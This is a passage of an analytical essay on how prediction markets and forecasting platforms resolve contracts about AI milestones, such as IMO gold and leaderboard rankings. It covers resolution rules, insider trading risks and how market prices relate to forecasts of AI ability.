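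UMA token holders make the final decision on how a market settles, although an administrator can reset a market in an emergency. Shepstone estimates that half of all UMA tokens would have cost about $22 million in early 2026, when Polymarket held about $330 million of traders' money. The $22 million is only a rough guide to the cost of an attack, since buying so many tokens would raise their price and a blatantly false vote would probably make them worth much less. Vigna (2026) reports in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* that a lawsuit alleges the settlement process is open to manipulation.

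### An exchange that applies its own terms

Kalshi writes a contract's terms and files them with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, certifying that they comply with the law. In November 2024, for example, Kalshi (2024) filed a contract on how many points would separate OpenAI's best language model from Google's. After a contract expires, staff compare the terms with the named source. This can take from one hour to more than twelve. Traders can press a button to request settlement, but the request doesn't oblige Kalshi to act.

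If the outcome is in doubt, Kalshi may refer it to its Outcome Review Committee. Under Kalshi's rulebook (2025), the committee has 24 hours to decide, and its decision is final. Traders cannot start a review. The later rules in *Fractional shares* (Kalshi, 2026) keep the committee.

The rulebook also covers outcomes that nobody can determine. Suppose a contract requires an AI to finish within the contestants' time limit, and its developer refuses to disclose how long it ran. Kalshi could settle at the last traded price. If yes last traded at 60 cents, each yes contract would pay 60 cents and each no contract 40. In a thin market, this gives traders a reason to manipulate the final trade. Someone with 1,000 yes contracts would gain $200 by buying a single contract that raised the last price from 40 to 60 cents. Kalshi can reject a last price it considers unfair and let the committee divide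 the money.

In February 2026, Kalshi used the last price to settle a contract on who would perform at the Super Bowl. The rapper Cardi B danced on stage and mouthed lyrics, but Steptoe's *It's Not on the House* notes that she did not audibly sing or have a microphone. Kalshi paid 26 cents for yes and 74 cents for no, while Polymarket resolved its own contract to yes. A trader who held yes on Kalshi and no on Polymarket, expecting one of them to pay $1, received 26 cents for the pair.

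Staff also make simple errors. In January 2026, Kalshi settled several American football markets too early. At first it only refunded the stakes of traders who had correctly bet that the San Francisco 49ers would win more than 10.5 games. It paid them in full after a journalist's coverage drew more than a million views.

Kalshi's 2025 rulebook sends claims against the company to binding arbitration and gives traders two years to bring them, so Shepstone's conclusion that Kalshi offers no formal arbitration isn't quite right. However, the rulebook generally makes Kalshi liable only if the arbitrators find gross negligence, recklessness or fraud. A trader who shows only that Kalshi misread a contract would probably lose.

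### Sources, reports and judges

A resolver's freedom also depends on what evidence the criteria allow. If the criteria name a source, anyone can check it, but the source may never rule on the event, as happened with Polymarket's 2025 IMO contract.

A source can also publish too late. Polymarket's *Next xAI Model* concerned the score that a new model from the company xAI would get when it first appeared on a public leaderboard. The contract would resolve to no if the leaderboard showed no score by the end of the seventh day after release. Suppose there is a 15% chance that the leaderboard misses this deadline, and an 80% chance that the model reaches the required score if it is listed in time. A yes share is then worth 0.85 × 0.8, or 68 cents, which is 12 cents less than it would be worth without the risk of a late listing.

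Criteria that accept "credible reports" avoid this problem because the resolver can use any good account. Polymarket's *Will GPT-5 be released on August 6* combined official information from OpenAI with "a consensus of credible reporting". That is reasonable for a product release, since OpenAI knows whether it has released a product and reporters can try it.

A contest score is different. When OpenAI announced its 35 points in July 2025, journalists had no independent evidence of how the system had run, so ten articles repeating the announcement would still be one piece of evidence. The articles' wording may matter too, because many headlines credited an AI with a "gold medal", and a contract based on press reports would probably have paid out even if read literally. A stricter clause could require a report to identify who outside the company checked the result and what they checked.

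The third option is to name a judge. Christiano, for example, could weigh evidence that no list of sources would have covered. But if the judge stays silent, the market has no answer, and nobody can oblige him to speak. One trader on Manifold worried that one of the two bettors would admit he had lost by the letter of the bet but still count the result as a correct prediction "at least in spirit". The question had no rule for silence or for a mixed verdict like this. Naming a deputy judge, and setting a default outcome if neither judge has ruled by a certain date, would solve most of these problems.

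### "Best AI model" contracts

The largest AI contracts use a leaderboard instead of press reports or judges. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025* depended on Chatbot Arena scores. By the end of 2025, traders had exchanged about $6 million on it, roughly six times as much as on Polymarket's IMO contract for the same year. LMArena, which operates the site, also offers "style control", a statistical adjustment that tries to remove the advantage of long or heavily formatted answers. Turning the adjustment on or off can change the order of the models.

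Other companies' apps show how the rules have varied. Robinhood, which sends its customers' trades to Kalshi, reproduces Kalshi's terms in *Best AI at the end of 2025* and *Best AI this week*. Polymarket's rules appear in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, *Which company has top AI model end of December?* and *Best AI model on April 17?*, and in Polymarket's own *Best AI model on August 31?* from 2026.

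| Contract | Ordered by | Style control | If there is a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, end of 2025 | Rank | Off | Every outcome resolves to no |
| Kalshi, June 20, 2026 | Rank | Off | Higher score, then more votes, then earlier release |
| Polymarket, August 2025 | Score | Off | First company in the alphabet |
| Polymarket, end of 2025 | Score | Not mentioned | First company in the alphabet |
| Polymarket, December 2025, second version | Score | On | First company in the alphabet |
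| Polymarket, April 17, 2026 | Score | Off | First model name in the alphabet |
| Polymarket, August 31, 2026 | Rank | Off | Higher unrounded score, then the alphabet |

Style control was on by default in December 2025, so anyone who followed the link in Polymarket's $6 million contract would have seen the adjusted scores. But Polymarket also offered a separate December contract labelled "Style Control On", which suggests it meant the main contract to use unadjusted scores. If the two settings had put different companies first, traders backing either company would have had a good argument.

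The style control setting also made headlines a poor guide to how the market would resolve. CSET's *Worth Knowing* reported that GPT-5 had taken the top spot on the leaderboard after its release in August 2025. Polymarket's contract for that month used the ranking without style control, so a trader who read the news still had to check the leaderboard with that setting turned off.

Ties are common in Kalshi's contracts because they use "Rank (UB)", which accounts for margins of error. A model drops a place only when another scores higher by more than their two margins combined. If the top two models score 1,460 and 1,455, each with a margin of 8 points, they share first place. Under the rule for the end of 2025, neither company's contract would have paid. If traders saw a 30% chance of a tie, the yes prices for all companies should have added up to only 70 cents. Read literally, the rule also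 meant that Google's contract would not have paid if two Google models had tied for first.

Under Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* terms, the higher score breaks a tie for first rank, so rank doesn't affect who wins. The highest scorer always ranks first, because no other model can be better than it by more than the margins of error, and it then wins any tie. For the same reason, Polymarket's switch from score to rank, which it had made by the time of Accrue's *Best AI model on May 8*, matters less than it seems. The useful change was to compare unrounded scores before breaking ties alphabetically.

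Kalshi's terms use the LMArena leaderboard at 10 a.m. Eastern Time, and Polymarket's use it at noon. If LMArena added a new leader at 11 a.m., the platforms would name different winners for the same day.

By August 2026 Polymarket's daily contract had become specific enough to separate effort settings of the same model. Traders priced Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 53% on "high" and 45% on "max", so nearly all the uncertainty was between those two settings. Polymarket also excluded models marked "AutoEval". If the leaderboard disappeared for good, the 2025 contract would have used "another resolution source", without naming one. The 2026 contract would resolve to "Other", which traders could buy for about a cent. Kalshi's rulebook lets it replace a source that becomes unavailable or changes significantly, even after trading has begun.

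### Changing the rules after trading begins

The power to replace a source is one example of a wider problem. Some cases come up only after people have bet, and any new rule then moves money from one side to the other. The title of Manifold's market on the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet originally included "by 2025", which could mean before 2025 began. In July 2024 an editor changed this to "by the end of 2025". The description supported the change, but a trader who had relied on the old title may have been betting on a deadline a year earlier.

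Polymarket publishes clarifications as "Additional context". Under its guidance, these cannot change a question's fundamental intent, and UMA voters should consider them. UMA has shown them inside its voting app since May 2025. Shepstone cites an analysis that found voters had never overturned a clarification. In practice, Polymarket's staff can often decide a disputed market without casting a vote. For example, after Donald Trump mentioned China at a cryptocurrency summit, Polymarket ruled that this did not count for a contract on whether he would say "China".

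Kalshi changes its contract rules through filings with the CFTC. In October 2025, its *CFTC Emergency Rule Filing Regarding the Determination of Election Contracts* (2025) amended election contracts that Kalshi had already certified. In March 2026, Kalshi added a rule to its rulebook that settles a contract about a person who dies at the last price before the death. This followed a dispute over a contract with $21.7 million in trading, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*. Kalshi had already relied on a similar exception in that contract's rules, but many traders had evidently missed it.

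Many of these disputes are about whether the resolver should follow a contract's words or their apparent purpose. When US forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, Polymarket's contract on an invasion resolved to no because its terms required an operation intended to establish control over territory. In June, a $345 million contract on peace with Iran stalled over whether an interim agreement could be "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*). Following the words rewards traders who study the rules, while following the purpose protects those who relied on the title. Traders can cope with either approach if they know which one the resolver will take. Otherwise, the price reflects that uncertainty even when nobody disputes the facts. For example, if a yes depends on a generous reading and traders think the resolver has a 30% chance of adopting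 it, a yes share is worth 30 cents.

Platforms sometimes remove a contract instead of settling it. In October 2026 Polymarket removed one on whether prosecutors would charge men accused of raping a Cornell student (ABC News, *Polymarket removes contract allowing users to wager on accused Cornell students' fate*, 2026). If the platform refunds everyone what they paid, the possibility of cancellation shouldn't change a contract's price much. But a refund can still be unfair to someone who bought an AI contract at 20 cents and saw it rise to 90 after a good result, because they would get back only 20.

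### People who know the result early

Lab staff may know an AI's score days before the public does. In July 2025, the price in Manifold's market on the bet rose from 45% to 93%. If a real-money market had moved the same way, an OpenAI employee could have bought 1,000 contracts for $450 and soon sold them for $930. The three medallists who marked the proofs could have done the same.

OpenAI has fired an employee over prediction market trading. The company's Fidji Simo told staff that the person had used confidential information in connection with markets such as Polymarket, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI has not disclosed the trades, so they may have had nothing to do with a contest. Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading* reports that the data company Unusual Whales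 flagged 77 suspicious positions around OpenAI events since March 2023, spread over 60 cryptocurrency wallets. Unusual Whales looked at signs such as account age and bet size, which would also match some lucky outsiders.

Kalshi prohibits trading by anyone with access to material information that isn't public, and by employees of a contract's source. Solflare's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena?* repeats both bans for a leaderboard contract. If the IMO were the source for a similar contract, its employees couldn't trade, and coordinators who had seen an AI's marks would be insiders. Kalshi's rulebook also bans anyone with any influence over the outcome. Taken literally, this would exclude every trader who has voted on Chatbot Arena, though Kalshi almost certainly didn't intend that.

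Kalshi enforces these rules. Pollard (2026) reports in *MrBeast fired video editor after the predictions market Kalshi accused the employee* that the company accused a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast of insider trading after finding about $4,000 in trades with "near-perfect" success, and that his employer fired him. In February 2026, the CFTC's enforcement division advised that both the exchanges and the agency police prohibited trading in event contracts. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* (2026) adds that the CFTC began seeking comments on new rules in March.

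Some people defend insider trading because it moves prices towards the truth. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that the platforms have courted people with inside information as a source of "signal". But insiders profit at the expense of traders who don't have the information. If those traders expect to lose, they may stop trading, which leaves the price less informative when no insider is trading.

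The argument is weaker still for people who can change the outcome. A laboratory decides when to release a model and often when to announce a score. If a contract requires a public report by August 20, an employee who has bet on "No" could profit by persuading colleagues to wait until August 21. Staff may also have a good idea of a model's first public leaderboard score while outsiders are still betting on it, because companies can test private versions on Chatbot Arena before a release.

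## What the price says about AI ability

An OpenAI employee who learned on July 18, 2025 that the company's model had solved five IMO problems could have bought yes on Polymarket's 2025 contract and lost the entire stake. The employee would have been right about the AI, but the contract also required one of two named sources to recognise a winner, and it resolved no.

The price of such a contract is a forecast of whether all of its criteria will be met, and the AI's ability is only the first part. A trader can split this forecast into four events and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

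| Event | Chance, given the events above it | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| A system capable of gold exists in time | 0.8 | 80% |
| Someone makes a qualifying attempt with it, and it succeeds | 0.7 | 56% |
| A report appears before the deadline | 0.9 | 50% |
| The named source accepts the result | 0.5 | 25% |

The contract should trade at about 25 cents, even though the trader thinks there is an 80% chance that a capable system exists. Somebody who sees only the price can't recover the 80%, because the price would also be 25 cents if the chance of a capable system were 25% and the contract were certain to pay out if one existed. The price is therefore a lower limit on the chance that a capable system exists, although the true chance could be slightly lower because a resolver might accept a faulty claim when there is no such system.

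The other factors also reduce the effect of news about ability on the price. If a lab proved that it had a capable system, the first factor would rise to 1, but the price would rise only to 31.5 cents. The trader would also learn little about ability if the contract resolved no. Her estimate should fall only from 80% to 73%, because a capable system exists in most of the 74.8% of cases in which the contract resolves no.

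The price of Polymarket's 2026 contract came to depend almost entirely on the last factor, whether the sources would accept a winner. In June 2026 the contract traded at 82 cents. Acceptance was only one of the events needed for it to pay out, so a trader who thought that price fair was giving acceptance at least an 82% chance. By August, AI systems had got full marks and little except acceptance was still uncertain, but the price had fallen to 15 cents. Traders now put the chance of acceptance at less than a fifth of what the June price had implied.

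Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* covered the period before 2026 and took its outcome from the IMO Grand Challenge Committee and XTX Markets, the trading firm behind the AIMO Prize. Polymarket used in effect the same two sources. Similar prices on the two exchanges would therefore not have been independent opinions about AI, because both depended on the same few people recognising a winner.

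### Dividing one price by another

If one contract has all of another's conditions plus one more, dividing its price by the other's gives the chance that the extra condition is met, assuming the others are. Shortly before the 2025 exam, Manifold's "IMO 2025" market stood at 38% and its market on models published before the exam stood at 12%. Traders apparently thought that if any AI reached gold, there was about a one-in-three chance (12/38) that a model published before the exam would.

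The contracts weren't quite nested, since the narrower one accepted reports for almost two weeks longer. The ratio is also sensitive to small pricing errors. If the two prices were off by up to five points in opposite directions, the correct ratio could be anywhere from 16% (7/43) to 52% (17/33).

Questions that ask for a date allow a similar comparison. In mid-2025, the median forecasts listed beside Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) were January 10, 2026 for gold by a publicly available language model and June 21, 2026 for gold by an open-source AI. The IMO takes place every July and both dates fall between two exams, so they mostly reflect how forecasters divided their probability between one exam and the next. The five-month gap is therefore a poor estimate of how far open models trail.

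The main question on that page, about when somebody will win the AIMO Prize, illustrates the noise. Forecasters put 17% on 2025, 32% on 2026, 23.8% on 2027 and 35.8% on later years. Only one of these outcomes can happen, so the figures should total no more than 100%, but they add up to 108.6%.

Prices can also differ for reasons unrelated to wording. Fees hardly mattered on Polymarket's IMO contracts. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* lists no fees on about $1 million of trades, and traders in the 2026 contract had paid $5 in fees by mid-June. Thin trading mattered much more. The 2026 contract then had $1,596 of liquidity, so a trader who had read the rules could gain little by correcting the price. When yes stood at 57 cents, an automatic alert from Orrery suggested that traders might be reading new information from the Grand Challenge's website, although it reported only $60.08 in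 trading volume and a price change of 0.0 points.

Money tied up in a contract usually earns nothing until the contract settles. If a trader can earn 4% a year elsewhere and has five months to wait, she should pay at most 98.4 cents for a "no" contract that she is certain will win. This delay can keep the price of "yes" at a cent or two even when nobody expects it to win, but it can't explain a price of 15 cents.

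Play money adds a different kind of noise to the price, because traders lose no real money on careless bets. In Manifold's "IMO 2025" market, an automated account took the price of 63% as a sign that yes had a fair chance, and placed an order at 65%.

### A forecast that was wrong by a day and by years

Questions about benchmark scores should avoid much of this, because the test already exists and any system's result is a number on a known scale. In practice, the other factors still matter, but less.

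In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) reviewed a contest that his research group at Berkeley had launched in August 2021. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best AI score on each of four benchmarks as of June 30 in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics contest problems with short answers, the record in 2021 was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the actual best score was 50.3%.

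That result came out on June 30, the cut-off date, which Steinhardt had heard was a coincidence. If the paper had appeared a day later, the previous record of about 7% would have stood, and the forecasters would have been almost six points too optimistic instead of 38 points too pessimistic, even though the same AI would have existed.

Still, most of the error came from underestimating AI progress. Hypermind's software limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities, and Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that this limit had thrown off one of his other forecasts. But he was 90% sure that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong track record. Samotsvety had no such limit, and it gave a 75% chance that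 the MATH record would still be below roughly 50% in 2026. Alexander Wei, who later announced OpenAI's IMO result, was Steinhardt's doctoral student in 2021, when he predicted a score of 30% on MATH by July 2025.

The rules for what counted became more important in the second year. According to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the outcome was the highest accuracy credibly claimed for any machine-learning system, so developers could test their own models and use majority voting. The record that counted in June 2023 was 69.6%. The paper that reported it also described a better way of choosing among a model's answers, which improved performance by about another 10%, but Steinhardt excluded that method because its makers had trained it on data that the rules didn't allow.

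A few weeks after the cut-off, another paper reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could run code. A commenter on Steinhardt's review said this wouldn't count because somebody had ruled out calculators and scripts in early 2022. That ruling was in a comment under a Metaculus question, and another reader couldn't find any such rule in the question's text. The ban makes sense because a script can try all 1,000 possible answers to an AIME problem. But a forecaster who had predicted 85% for that autumn would have been almost exactly right or about 15 points too high, depending on whether the rules included a comment she might never have read.

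Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked Metaculus users to forecast the highest score reached before 2025. The question resolved at 94.8%, and their last estimate was 95%. Hypermind forecasters in 2021 had expected a little over 50% by June 2025. Metaculus users could keep updating until the question closed, when much of the answer was already public, so their last estimate is less impressive than the comparison with Hypermind suggests.

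### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about IMO gold directly in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which involved 169 people between June and October 2022. Some were experts in fields such as AI, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of prediction. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities participants assigned to what later happened.

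| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level IMO score in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The institute counted OpenAI's and Google's scores of 35 as gold, so the forecast didn't miss because of the question's wording. The wording doesn't explain the low forecasts either. Christiano thought that letting developers attempt the 2025 paper until December would have raised his 8% by only two points. The experts and superforecasters were both mostly wrong about AI, but the superforecasters' figure on the same question was about a quarter of the experts'. When AI reached gold, the experts gained 1.9 bits on the superforecasters, measured as in Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet.

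Some of the superforecasters' early error came from outdated information. In the tournament's first stage, their 95th percentile for the MATH record in 2024 was only 55%, although the 50.3% result came out around the time they were answering. Steinhardt suspects that some ran out of time. The superforecasters later raised their forecast.

The same advances in language models lay behind all four misses, so they aren't four separate mistakes. The two groups were about equally accurate across the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so the misses also don't show that the experts are better forecasters in general. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple extrapolation of current trends on those questions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion left both sides' views on existential risk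 nearly unchanged.

### Forecasting what laboratories will publish

Forecasters did much better in a survey by AI Digest, which asked 421 people to predict scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. Most respondents were early in their careers and expected rapid progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Benchmark | Record when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
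|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human baseline = 1) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low, partly because of what forecasters expected labs to publish. Many who explained their answers thought labs would withhold high scores, because these might suggest that their models were good at cyberattacks. Suppose a forecaster expected models to reach 80% but thought there was a 40% chance that no lab would publish a score above the old high of 35%. Her average forecast would be 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 35, or 62%. That could be 20 points too low even if she was almost exactly right about the models'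 ability. Other forecasters thought the benchmark was harder than it was, so Epoch's explanation accounts for only part of the gap.

Even the close forecasts depended on which test results were available. The RE-Bench outcome came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 on it, and Epoch thinks either might have scored higher. The recorded OSWorld result rose from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch published its comparison. The organisers also updated some starting figures several weeks after the survey opened, so some people forecast SWE-Bench from 55% and others from 71.7%.

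Counting a success on any of several attempts could have changed the FrontierMath result more than any of this. A trader in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* pointed out that the score at the time was 57% if a problem counted as solved when any run had solved it. A question with that rule would have resolved at least 16 points above AI Digest's 40.7%, and the survey's excellent forecast would have been a poor one.

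AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' persuasion risk from medium to high, and the median forecast was 40%. The question became impossible to resolve in April 2025, when OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risks. Questions like this tend to be missing from forecasters' track records, which usually cover only resolved questions. When Open Philanthropy reviewed the accuracy of Metaculus' AI forecasts, it could count 69 of 111 questions as unambiguously resolved by June 2023, though some of the others may still have been open.

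AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* mentions that Lifland kept his name off the 2025 leaderboard because he was in charge of resolutions and the scoring method.

The researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, made predictions for 2026 in January. By early March, her forecast of the length of software task that AI could complete half the time already looked too low, which was an error about AI's ability. She had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she writes that she decided mid-year, as AI proved dozens of theorems, that this prediction had clearly failed, but then found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed. After a theorem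 is proved, somebody still has to write up the proof and submit it, and the journal's editors have to accept it.

### Whether the gold of 2025 was news

Even a market with flawless wording settles on a score, which may be weak evidence of ability. Before the 2025 exam, Epoch AI (2025) called medals "a fickle metric" because students and AI systems find different problems hard. It gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold but only a 5% chance of an impressively creative result. Nearly all of the 70% came from possible exams with problems that AlphaProof could solve by long case analysis, as it had solved problem 6 in 2024.

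Nobody could score the 70%, because Google entered a Gemini model instead of AlphaProof. According to a footnote, the odds assumed that Google would release AlphaProof's results, which it might do only if they were impressive.

Epoch gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, and a 5% chance that one would either produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6. Two language models then solved problem 3. Read literally, the 5% event happened, but only because problem 3 was unusually easy that year. Epoch had used the problem's number as shorthand for its difficulty. Christiano's rule for identifying the hardest problem partly avoided this pitfall.

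Three weeks after the exam, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the golds revealed little about AI progress. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, had rated the five solved problems at 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15 on his difficulty scale, and the sixth at 50. Since 2000, only one other IMO had five or more problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems had reached 50. AI had already solved problems rated above 25. Google's Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. A system that could solve problems rated up to 26 and one that could solve problems rated up to 49 would therefore both have scored 35 points in 2025.

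The proofs supported the same conclusion. Problem 3 can be solved by substituting prime numbers into the given condition, an obvious thing to try, and both models did so. On problem 1, Chen's solution takes one sentence to reduce the problem to a smaller version of itself by removing a line from a triangular arrangement. The models used paragraphs of algebra to reach the same point.

The opposing view is that the method mattered more than the score. OpenAI's Noam Brown stressed that its system was a general reasoning model, not one built for the IMO, and used new techniques for tasks whose answers are hard to check. Mowshowitz found the gold surprising but not that big a deal in itself. He thought the method OpenAI said it had used was much more important, because the same techniques might work far outside mathematics.

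Epoch partly agrees. It thought the real achievement was reliability, since each model had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap. OpenAI also said its model recognised that it had no correct solution to problem 6, which Epoch found plausible. That ability would be useful, but the score doesn't reflect it, because a blank page and a confident wrong answer both get zero.

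Epoch is right that the exam couldn't show how hard a problem the models could solve, but "little" is too strong for the result as a whole. Epoch's main forecast for language models had been three problems, and they solved five. An easy exam explains some of that difference, but hardly all of it, because the best public model, which Epoch had been able to study beforehand, scored only about 13 points on the same exam. None of this affected the contracts, which would have paid the same for a specialised system that produced five proofs by brute force within the time limit. Epoch considered the extra days AlphaProof took in 2024 not particularly relevant, since engineers can usually speed a system up later, but the time limit was decisive for most of the contracts.

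Several systems got full marks in 2026 by solving all six problems, which removes the uncertainty about the hardest one. But a system that barely solved the last problem gets the same mark as one that could have solved much harder ones, so the exam no longer distinguishes between the best systems. As Epoch said before the 2025 exam, only someone who reads the proofs can judge whether the solutions were creative.

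For a contract on gold in 2027, the first factor is now close to 1. If the other three stayed at 0.7, 0.9 and 0.5, a yes share would trade at about 31 cents, and the remaining 69 cents would reflect doubts about who enters, when they report and what the source accepts.
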